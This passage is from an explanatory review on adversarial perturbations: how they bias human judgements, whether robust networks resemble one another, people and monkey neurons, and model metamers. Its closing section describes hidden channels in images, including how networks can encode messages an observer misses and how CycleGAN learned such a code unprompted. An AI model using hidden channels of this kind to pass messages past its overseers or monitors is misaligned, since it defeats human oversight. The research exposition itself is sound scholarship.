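Agreement at five times the chance rate may partly reflect which alternative labels people were offered. One fooling image shows a fluorescent orange curve, which the network calls a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other labels are chosen at random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve about as well. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident even though it could choose from all 1,000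 of its categories, including the competing ones.

The choice of image mattered just as much. When Dujmović and colleagues kept the same ten categories but used the fooling images that a separate group had judged least like the category, agreement fell below chance, even with random alternative labels. They also generated static that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18, and people matched none of these images to its category significantly more often than chance. People did no better with images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With competing labels, agreement was again below chance.

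So people can often see from a fooling image's colour or curves which labels might fit it, but they seldom see why the network assigns a particular one. These results don't tell us much about small perturbations, because a fooling image is made without an original photograph or a limit on the size of the change. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see the target class in a photograph with a tiny change to every pixel, even in a forced choice.

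### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested that doubtful case next. They put two altered versions of one photograph side by side, asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" and left both on the screen until the participant answered. Both versions had the same visible content, so participants couldn't use it to choose between them. The perturbations were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. They came from attacks on six networks, and the search favoured perturbations that still work after rotation, shifting and resizing, because online participants sit at different distances from different screens.

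| Experiment | One version | The other version | People | Choices of the predicted version, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, perturbed to raise the networks' "cat" score | The same cat, perturbed to lower it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same picture with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same picture, perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

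(Cats and trucks represent several categories here.) Experiment 2 uses the most natural question, but its results could have an obvious alternative explanation. An attack might raise the "cat" score by sharpening the cat and lower it by blurring the cat. People who simply prefer the sharper cat would then agree with the networks.

Flipping the perturbation in Experiment 3 rules out that explanation, because both versions contain the same pattern with the same mixture of fine and coarse detail. But flipping introduces a smaller problem, because a pattern that lines up with the picture may be more or less noticeable than its mirror image, and people might pick whichever version looks more damaged. In a separate control, the unflipped versions did look more distorted, but according to Veerabadran and colleagues, the judgements in Experiment 3 did not follow perceived distortion.

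Experiment 4 controls for distortion better by asking two questions about the same pair of images. If one image is perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", someone who always picks the more distorted image will agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, which averages 50%. Any other habit that ignores the question cancels in the same way. However, the questions are strange, and people asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the question differently.

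In each of the three experiments, people showed a bias above chance for all four categories or pairs. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was already reliable for perturbations of two brightness levels, where people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted version 52% of the time.

A bias of two percentage points can be reliable if there are enough answers. Each person judged 96 pairs, or about 24 at each size. Someone who guesses on 24 questions will typically score about 10 points away from 50%, so one person's score of 52% is not evidence of a bias. If all 389 people guessed, their average over about 9,300 answers would typically be only half a point away from 50%, and a two-point bias is about four times that.

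The same arithmetic weakens the paper's case that the effect did not come entirely from a few pictures with an obviously cat-like smudge. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that the bias per picture was close to a normal distribution, with no sign of outliers. But each altered picture received only about 24 answers, so chance alone would spread the results by some 10 points in a roughly normal shape. That spread could easily hide a minority of pictures with a real effect and a majority with none.

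A more informative test is whether people and networks respond to the same pictures. Across pictures, the human bias correlated weakly with the bias of a network that was not used in the attack, at 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Strong correlations were very unlikely with so few answers per picture.

It is less clear whether participants noticed the alterations. Redgrave and Czajka's results with bird photographs suggest that a change of two levels is near the threshold for noticing. Seeing both versions side by side may also make a difference easier to spot. The bias doesn't depend on whether participants noticed, since people may see that two pictures differ without knowing why one seems more like a cat.

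No other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication as of December 2026. The three experiments support one another, but they share a team, a recruitment platform and an attack method. In the newest human test, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied a different question, about pictures on which robust networks disagree.

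### Do some networks' perturbations sway people more?

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from ViTs. The two groups of networks had the same training data and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). In a repeat of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the ViTs. Both figures are reliably above 50%, but the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

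Convolutional networks borrow some of their layout from the visual cortex, while a ViT relates distant parts of an image directly, which the cortex doesn't do in the same way. If people responded to the perturbations because the networks resemble the cortex, the convolutional perturbations should have worked better than the ViT's. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are instead sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images.

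Experiment 5 compared the two designs directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed with each design towards the same category, and chose the version that looked more like that category. They chose the ViT version more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

The proposed explanation is that ViTs rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. The ViT perturbations followed the outlines in the photograph more closely, and an automatic edge detector found more edges in them. People's preference within a pair also rose with the difference in edge strength (correlation 0.16). On the test with repainted pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, the ViTs scored 46.9% for shape and the convolutional networks scored 41.7%.

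Each piece of this evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, and the repainted pictures have the faults that Burgert, Kim and their colleagues later described. Experiment 5 is also less well controlled than Experiment 4, because both versions of a picture are perturbed towards the same category and the question never changes. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast, but the ViT perturbations contain more visible structure, so someone who always picks the picture with more structure would choose them whatever the category. Asking about an unrelated category as well would have shown whether people were responding to the category or only to the amount of structure.

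### What would make the comparison fair?

A weak human response might be due more to the test than to the person. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsiness had hidden what they know.

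Better tests can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

When comparing human and machine vision, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. The retina model of Elsayed and colleagues gives a machine a human limit. Without such a limit, an attack can use detail that the eye blurs away, and some published perturbations are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Zhou and Firestone's lists of labels give people a machine's limit. A network can't answer "grey bars on a swirling background", so a person who is allowed to give that answer has an easier task.

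The clearest case for sensitive tests comes from sound. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, used spoken phrases from which a program had removed everything that a speech recogniser doesn't need. In earlier work, no listener could write down what such recordings said. Lepori and Firestone offered two options instead, so that guessing would score 50%:

- Listeners told a recording from the same recording played backwards 70.6% of the time.
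- They picked the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time. In a second version, which showed the options only after the recording had finished, they scored 69.8% on phrases they had played just once.
- They picked the answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time.

The results for images support part of this argument. Perturbations that cause few naming errors still produce a measurable bias in a two-way comparison, so naming is an insensitive test. But the recordings began as real sentences, so the listeners were recovering speech that was there. An image of an omelette perturbed towards "cat" contains no cat, so a sensitive test can show that people lean towards the network's answer without showing that they would ever give it.

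The explanation based on the limits of the eye has less support. Elsayed and colleagues did not measure how people respond to perturbations made without the retina model. They only showed one picture of a cat that looked less like a dog when the perturbation was made without it. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the retina model was not essential and did not reliably strengthen the bias by much. Dujmović and colleagues add that people can interpret only some of the fooling images that a single algorithm produces. They also point out that networks fail after changes of colour or pose that anyone can see.

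Limiting people to a short glimpse of an image may not make them comparable to networks. The hope is that the first sweep of activity through the brain resembles a network with no feedback, and that differences arise later. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examined which images are hard for people and for networks, and concluded that the differences arise early. The paper is not specifically about adversarial perturbations, but it makes it less likely that time alone explains the differences between people and networks.

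Restricting people to a network's labels creates a problem because the result depends on which labels the experimenter picks. The drop from 49.8% to 28.5% came from changing three words on the screen. Offering all 1,000 labels would be fair, but the list would be too long for anyone to use.

Firestone expects some differences between people and networks to remain after every adjustment. Firestone's example is that convolutional networks had failed to learn to tell whether two drawn shapes are the same, although the task has only two possible answers and people find it trivial. Such conclusions may still need revising, because Funke, Borowski and colleagues later argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions.

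### Why the bias is small when the network's failure is large

For perturbations of two brightness levels, the human figure was 52%, compared with 85.3% for a network not used in the attack. Inattention can't explain the gap. If people responded as the network did when they were attentive and guessed when they weren't, a figure of 52% would mean they were attentive on only 6% of trials. But each session included eight questions with an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of them.

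The earlier example with measurements A and B shows how one pattern can affect a classifier and a person so differently. The best classifier multiplied the robust A by 4 and the fragile B by 250, so lowering B by 0.2 reversed its answer. If a person multiplied A by 4 but B by only 0.25, a thousandth of the classifier's weight, the same attack would lower their score for a typical picture (A = 1, B = 0.1) from 4.025 to 3.975.

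Suppose the person's judgement also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The person will then misname the picture about once in 30,000 attempts, with or without the attack. When the person compares the two versions, A does not help, because it is the same in both. Only the difference of 0.05 remains, and if the comparison has the same random variation, that difference leads to the predicted choice 52% of the time. So a person can name pictures almost perfectly and still have a reliable bias when comparing them.

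The example also gives a reason to worry less about a risk that Veerabadran and colleagues raise, that someone could subtly alter images to sway large numbers of people. A difference of two percentage points matters across a population when everything else is equal, as with two versions of the same omelette image, but in most decisions the visible content will outweigh it. The experiments also don't show that an attack could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, since they tested only categories such as cats and bottles.

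We don't know why people would give fragile patterns so little weight. One possible reason is that they use a narrower range of detail than networks do. According to *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, people recognise objects using a band of spatial frequencies only two octaves wide, so the finest useful stripes are about four times as fine as the coarsest. Networks often use a much broader band. Perturbations for ordinary networks are spread over all frequencies, so they would fall largely outside the human band. An experiment could test whether a perturbation confined to that band biases people more than an equally large one spread over all frequencies, as this explanation predicts.

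Veerabadran and colleagues list other possible explanations: people learn from richer environments, use vision for many purposes, perceive objects in three dimensions, and have many feedback connections in their brains. Networks have become somewhat more robust when given more data, several tasks or feedback, so these explanations are all plausible, but none stands out.

Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers designed the perturbations for networks, and perturbations often transfer poorly even between different families of network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that small perturbations made with standard networks barely change people's answers, while those made with robust networks can change them. Small perturbations may therefore influence people more than one would infer from the 52% result, when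 they are made with a suitable network.

The bias does not prove that people use non-robust features. In the example, raising A by 0.0125 would produce the same 52% as raising B by 0.2. A small attack can slightly shift a robust feature, as Goh's measurements of leakage showed for the random-target training set, and people comparing two otherwise identical pictures would pick up that shift. They might be responding weakly to the patterns that dominate a network's answer, or fully to a trace of fur or an ear that the attack also added.

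To separate these explanations, one could repeat Experiment 4 with perturbations that change an ordinary network's answer but leave a robust network's representation almost unchanged. If people still favoured the targeted category, a trace of ordinary visible features would be a much less likely explanation.

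## Do robust networks see alike, and as people do?

The experiment just proposed would use a robust network's representation as a stand-in for what people can see. This assumes that robust networks resemble people. It also assumes that they resemble one another, because otherwise the result would depend on which network the experimenter picked. Both assumptions are plausible. Adversarial training suppresses fragile features, and in some networks it also reduces superposition, so it may leave fewer ways to solve the same task. The remaining features also look more familiar to people. But two networks with similar activations can still give different answers, and a network that responds to the same changes as a person can give different answers from that person about ordinary photographs.

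### Similar activations from different features

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained for the same task learn the same features. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a modified version, in which networks with different architectures learn similar features if they have to be robust.

Researchers usually test this with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can compare two networks even though their neurons have no common order. They show both networks the same photographs, record one layer's activations in each, and calculate how strongly the two sets correlate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each layer had a single neuron, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two neurons.

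Two networks can have a high CKA score without sharing features. In *a better index of similarity*, a web article about the method, Jones imagines a neuron in one network that detects cats' ears and a neuron in another that detects cats' tails. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show cats, 45 of them with visible ears, 45 with a visible tail and 40 with both. CKA is then 0.78.

Jones and colleagues get around this with image inversion, the matching procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had used to build their robustified training set. They take a picture from one category, such as a toucan, and adjust it until the first network represents it like a target image from another category, such as a cat. They do this for many pairs, then show both networks the resulting images and compute CKA on those.

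With the tail-detecting network, the procedure gives the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, because that network does not detect ears. The other network's ear neuron therefore does not fire, and CKA in the example falls almost to zero.

Real networks behaved similarly. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on inverted ones. Making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, including less robust ones. Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap between robust and ordinary networks is asymmetric. This is probably because ordinary networks use many of the robust features, along with fragile ones that robust networks don't use.

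Springer and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Universal Features*, had already argued that even slightly robust networks have features that overlap with those of all other networks trained on the same data. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently developed the inversion measure. Their adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks had high similarity on CIFAR-10 despite their different architectures, but similarity dropped when they compared a robust network with an ordinary one.

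### Similar representations, different answers

If training one robust network amounts to training them all, robust networks should give the same answers. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this on ImageNet, a 100-category subset of it, and CIFAR-10. Each comparison covered up to seven convolutional architectures trained with the same L2 budget. The budgets ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 3, or to 1 for CIFAR-10.

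On ordinary photographs, networks agreed less often as their robustness increased. On inverted images they agreed more often, though they still disagreed on many.

Agreement on ordinary photographs drops partly because robust networks make more mistakes, and two networks can be wrong in different ways. An ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-16 classify 75.80% and 73.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so they could agree on anything from 49.5% to 97.9% of the photographs. With a training budget of 3, their accuracies are 62.83% and 56.79%, and the possible range is 19.6% to 94.0%. Relative to this range, agreement rises with robustness, as Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge, although they consider the lower limit unrealistic. The results therefore show that robust networks do not converge on the same answers, but they are weak evidence that the networks become less alike.

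The next question was whether the representations differ too. CKA has known weaknesses, so Klabunde and colleagues added three other measures:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one network's set of points to fit the other's as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains.
- Jaccard similarity finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different ones in the two lists together. Two lists with five neighbours in common score 5/15, or 0.33.
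- Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of points, such as how they cluster.

On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness. On the other two collections, only Jaccard similarity rose with robustness for ordinary photographs. For inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three collections. However, the CIFAR-10 networks are not a very good test, because their accuracy at the largest budget ranged from 57.48% to 86.14%, and poorly trained networks may differ for reasons unrelated to robustness.

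On ImageNet, the networks' representations become more alike but their answers do not. To explain this, Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the networks disagree on images that they represent differently. By three of the four measures, the representations were more similar for the images on which the networks disagreed. By the fourth, Jaccard similarity, they were less similar, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

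That left the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. Klabunde and colleagues removed it from the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on ordinary images, keeping the rest of each network fixed. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which should have reduced agreement, but they agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers of either robust or ordinary networks did. Pairs that included the weak ResNet-18 were an exception. The original last layers had evidently learned different mappings from similar representations to answers. Klabunde and colleagues suggest this happens because the earlier layers become similar only late in training, leaving the last layer little time to adjust.

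Low confidence may add to the disagreement. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give the correct category a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. Smaller margins allow small differences between two last layers to change more answers.

The modified hypothesis therefore holds better for the features that robust networks extract from an image than for how they use those features. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Klabunde and colleagues included a vision transformer, so the evidence supports the hypothesis for convolutional networks, but not "whatever the architecture".

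### Images that only a network takes for a photograph

A model metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example. It is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural photograph, even if it looks quite different to a person. The name comes from research on colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers much as inverted images are made, but started from random noise instead of another photograph. They adjusted the noise until the activations at a chosen layer matched those for the photograph. Each layer in these networks depends only on earlier ones, so all later layers matched too, including the final answer. People looked at the metamers and chose one of 16 categories for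 each.

People could recognise metamers made from the early layers of ten networks with standard training. Metamers from the last layers often looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing on them. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on pictures repainted to make texture a poor guide to the category. The latter result suggests that a preference for texture doesn't explain the mismatch between networks and people.

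Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late layers were never as recognisable as photographs. The task also made them seem more recognisable than they were, because people can often pick the right one of 16 categories for a badly distorted image. Feather and colleagues also forced an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth. This helped, but less than adversarial training did, so reduced grain doesn't fully explain the benefit of robust networks.

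More robustness did not reliably make metamers easier to recognise. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two variants of AlexNet show the same thing. One variant blurs its activations before shrinking them, which avoids aliasing, the false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too coarsely. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise during training. They were about equally robust, but the first variant's metamers were much more recognisable, especially those from its middle layers.

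Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks classified correctly. The researchers conclude that much of the mismatch comes from idiosyncratic invariances, which are changes that one network ignores but other networks and people do not. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, which would explain why it makes networks more like both one another and people.

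People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, but nobody can make metamers for an individual person to check, because that would require reading out brain activity in detail and computing gradients through it. Feather and colleagues answer that a recognition system does not need such invariances, since changes in training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks. Passing the metamer test would also prove little by itself, because a network that copied its input from layer to layer would pass.

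### Small changes that do alter what people see

Metamers show what a network ignores. Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people are sensitive to the same changes as a robust network. They used ResNet-50 networks to perturb photographs from nine animal categories, showed each picture to people for a fifth of a second, and asked them to name the animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers, in line with the bias of a few percentage points that others have measured.

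By contrast, when perturbations came from a network trained with an L2 budget of 3 and had an L2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the perturbations aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, with the same limit on the change, had no such effect. Results were similar for viewing times of 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so the errors didn't depend on brief viewing.

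However, an L2 size of 30 is not small by the usual standard. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of such an image, would shift each value by about 20 brightness levels. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and because random noise of size 30 does not change people's answers. Many of the perturbed pictures visibly contain parts of the target animal. These pictures are not adversarial examples as defined at the start, because people change their answers too.

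The experiment shows that a robust network can find efficient ways to change what people see. Its gradient reveals a good deal about how to make a dog look like a frog to people with as little change as possible, whereas an ordinary network's gradient reveals almost nothing. The match with people was incomplete, because perturbations had to be about twice as large to lower people's accuracy as much as a second robust network's. Perturbations from a network trained with a budget of 3 also worked better on people than those from networks trained with a budget of 1 or 10, so the most robust network was not the best guide to human perception.

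### Models that predict brain scans

Neuroscientists often use image classifiers to predict brain activity. They take the features from one layer of a network and fit a weighted sum of them to the responses a scanner recorded while people looked at photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, did this for brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. Fourteen different networks predicted the responses about equally well, which could mean that they all captured the same thing.

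The perturbations suggest that they had not. McNeal and Ratan Murty looked for the small changes to a photograph (L2 size 5) that would most alter a model's prediction. People in a small pilot test could not detect changes of this size. Each perturbation strongly affected the model it was made for and barely affected the other ordinary models. The directions in which two models were most sensitive were nearly at right angles. Like the detectors for ears and tails, the models may rely on different features that occur together in photographs. They would then predict equally well until someone changed one feature without the other.

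Models built on robust networks shared more of their sensitive directions. Perturbations of size 5 were too weak to change these models' predictions much, so McNeal and Ratan Murty used larger ones, just large enough to change each model's prediction by a fixed amount. These perturbations also changed the predictions of other models, especially robust ones, and they looked meaningful. Those for the face region made pictures look either more like faces or less like them, and those meant to raise the response of the scene region turned people into parts of the background.

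Two features of the design weaken the comparison. All the robust networks were ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, while the ordinary networks were much more varied, so some of the overlap may come from the shared architecture. The robust networks' perturbations in the second test were also larger, and larger perturbations tend to transfer more easily. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared them with random noise of the same size, but a fairer control would enlarge an ordinary network's perturbations to match. They also did not show the perturbed images to people in a scanner, so it is unknown whether the images would change the brain's responses as predicted.

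### Agreement with the visual cortex of monkeys

Recordings from neurons allow a more direct comparison, and robust networks do no better on it than ordinary ones. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) tests whether networks and monkeys find the same pictures easy or hard to tell apart.

A picture's decision variable shows how strongly the evidence favours one category over another, such as "car" over "plane". It is the picture's position along the direction that best separates the two categories in a network's representation or in the activity of a monkey's neurons. To compare two observers, researchers correlate these values using pictures from one category at a time. For example, one observer might give three cars the scores 3, 2 and 1, while another gives the same cars 1, 2 and 3. Both classify every car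 correctly, since all the scores are positive, but the correlation is −1 because they disagree about which car is the clearest example.

Noise in the recordings makes any two observers look less alike than they are. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons in half and divided the correlation between observers by the correlation between the two halves within the same observer. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.8 in both of two animals and the raw correlation between the animals is 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.56.

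They applied the method to two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures from eight categories, using 100 neurons per animal from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two areas involved in recognising objects.

| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 ordinary ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger collections | 0.24 |
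| Monkeys and 9 robust networks | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The robust networks agreed with one another more than the two monkeys agreed with each other, but they agreed with the monkeys no more than ordinary networks did. The robust networks had similar adversarial training, which may account for some of their agreement with one another (0.69). Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70).

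The sample was small, with two monkeys and a hundred neurons in each, and the objects may not have mattered to the monkeys as they would to people. Still, robust networks seem to converge on a solution of their own, and the result makes it hard to argue that they all converge on the one primates use.

This does not contradict the perturbation experiments, which measure something different. Suppose a person judges how dog-like a picture is by adding up fur and posture, while a robust network adds up fur and background. If the three vary independently and by equal amounts, their scores correlate at only 0.5 across ordinary photographs. But a perturbation that adds fur raises both scores by the same amount. A network can therefore predict well which changes influence people and still rank ordinary pictures quite differently from the way people do.

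### Controlling neurons with nearly invisible changes

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a robust ResNet-50 to control the activity of neurons in three macaques. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex to some 10,000 photographs, and fitted the network's features to those responses. Overnight, they computed perturbations of new photographs that should raise the activity of chosen sites without changing that of the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed photographs.

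The method worked well, though less well than the model had predicted. On average, it moved activity 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, and a site's normal range spans about four. The intended change was roughly two and a half times the unintended change. One site produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones.

This seems to conflict with the low correlations that Qian and colleagues measured. One likely reason for the difference is the fitting step. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used thousands of recorded responses to select and reweight the network's features for particular neurons, whereas Qian and colleagues used the direction that best separated the categories in the network's own representation. A robust network may contain many of the same features as a monkey's brain but combine them differently. Gaziv,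 Goulding and colleagues also did not test an ordinary network, so their experiment can't show how much of the success is due to robustness.

The pictures looked almost unchanged to the researchers. If that holds for the monkeys too, neurons at a late stage of visual processing can respond strongly to changes that hardly affect what the animal sees. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same percept, but they did not measure what the monkeys perceived. A person's visual system may also register a perturbation that doesn't change their answer.

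### What robust networks still accept

Robustness removes some differences between networks and people but does not produce human-like vision. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a network responds to images far from the training set, and the network may confidently classify images there that no person would recognise.

Salvatore and colleagues explored such images. For each CIFAR-10 category, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the category a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images occupy, using the participation ratio

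(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance count as ten, and directions with very little variance add almost nothing.

For an ordinary network, the images of one category occupied about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. Across 18 networks, the number fell as robustness rose, but was still about 250 for the most robust ones. Most of the images looked like noise. One network with 71.07% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the categories with the fewest dimensions, but its images of other categories were unrecognisable.

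The comparison with photographs somewhat exaggerates the gap. People also accept drawings, grainy prints and badly lit snapshots as cats, so the images they would call cats surely span more dimensions than the CIFAR-10 photographs do. The 90% threshold is also unusually strict for robust networks, which are seldom that confident about real photographs. But neither point explains why a network would confidently classify noise as a frog. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks will not become fully robust until the set of images they accept as members of a class shrinks towards the set that people accept.

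A robust network is therefore only a rough stand-in for a human observer. People may see a perturbation that leaves the network's representation unchanged, because the network has invariances that people lack. An experimenter who wants to remove visible traces from a perturbation should use several robust networks with different architectures, then ask people whether they can identify anything in what is left.

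## Can trained systems hide information in images?

A faint pattern can make a network produce not just a wrong category but a long and exact output, such as a line of text or a second picture. The pattern then works as a message. A hidden channel of this kind has four parts:

- a sender, which writes the message
- a receiver, which reads it
- a carrier, such as a photograph, that still looks ordinary with the message in it
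- an observer, who sees the carrier and misses the message

The observer can be a person or another network, and can miss a message either by not noticing it or by being unable to read it.

The mislabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues nearly fit this description, but their patterns match evidence in ordinary photographs. Two networks that train together could develop a private code that corresponds to nothing in photographs. One way to distinguish these cases is to test whether a network that never trained with the sender can decode the message.

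### How much a picture can hold

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The simplest way to hide a message in them is to make each value even for a 0 and odd for a 1. This changes each value by at most one brightness level and leaves about half of them unchanged. The image can hold 150,528 bits this way, enough for about 3,000 words of plain English text.

*Adversarial Embedding* (2019) hides a message in the categories that a classifier assigns to a series of images. The sender perturbs each image so that the classifier puts it in a chosen category, and the receiver runs the same classifier and reads the categories in order, like digits. One of ImageNet's 1,000 categories can encode only about 10 bits, so this method would need about 15,000 images to send what the even-odd code fits into one.

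The even-odd code works only if nothing alters the file. JPEG compression or random changes of one level would scramble it. A sender can make a message more durable by repeating it, which leaves less room, or by strengthening it, which makes the changes easier to see. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained networks to hide just 30 bits in colour images 128 pixels wide. After JPEG compression, a receiver trained only on undamaged images got 50% of the bits right, no better than guessing. Training with simulated compression raised this to 85%.

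### A code that nobody asked for

CycleGAN, a method from 2017, translates between two collections of pictures without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps.

1. A translator F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and a second translator G turns a map y into a photograph G(y).
2. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell generated maps and photographs from real ones. The translators' loss is lower when the discriminators fail.
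3. Each picture also makes a round trip through both translators. The cycle loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖, penalises any difference between the original and what comes back.
4. Training adjusts F and G together to lower the total loss.

The cycle loss is meant to make F draw a map of the actual place, not just any realistic map. But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many photographs, with different roof colours and tree positions, fit the same map. If F drew only what real maps contain, G would have to guess the rest, and the loss would stay high. The loss falls if F encodes the missing details in the map in a form that G can recover, as long as the discriminator still classifies the map as real.

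A faint code meets both conditions. Suppose one spot on a roof is 100 levels brighter than G would otherwise make it. F can brighten the map by two levels at that spot, and G can learn to multiply such small deviations by 50. This removes an error of 100 levels and hardly changes the map. Fine detail can carry the code because large areas of a map are a single colour, so G can treat that colour as the map and any variation from pixel to pixel as the code. The amplification also makes the code fragile, since a stray change of one level in the map would change the photograph by 50 levels.

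Chu and colleagues first noticed the code because the reconstructions contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey in the generated map. When they increased the map's local contrast, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked empty.

They then damaged the maps to find out where the information was. Random noise with a standard deviation of only three levels changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels varied together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine detail.

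Chu and colleagues also tested how changes to the code combine. They added a tree to a field in two copies of the photograph, in a different place in each, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced both trees without odd side effects, so the code is roughly additive. But when they added the change for one tree to the map of a different place, G did not always produce a tree, even though it had been trained with F.

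Chu and colleagues picked an aerial photograph x* and an unrelated map y, then adjusted y by gradient descent to minimise ‖G(y) − x*‖. The adjusted map looked the same as the original, but G turned it into the chosen photograph. This is a targeted adversarial attack in which the target is a whole picture instead of a category. The cycle loss has the same form, so Chu and colleagues describe CycleGAN's training as a continual attack on G, with F as the attacker.

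This differs greatly from an attack on a classifier, whose training doesn't reward it for being fooled. G is learning too, and its loss falls when the attack succeeds. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, so G became easier to attack.

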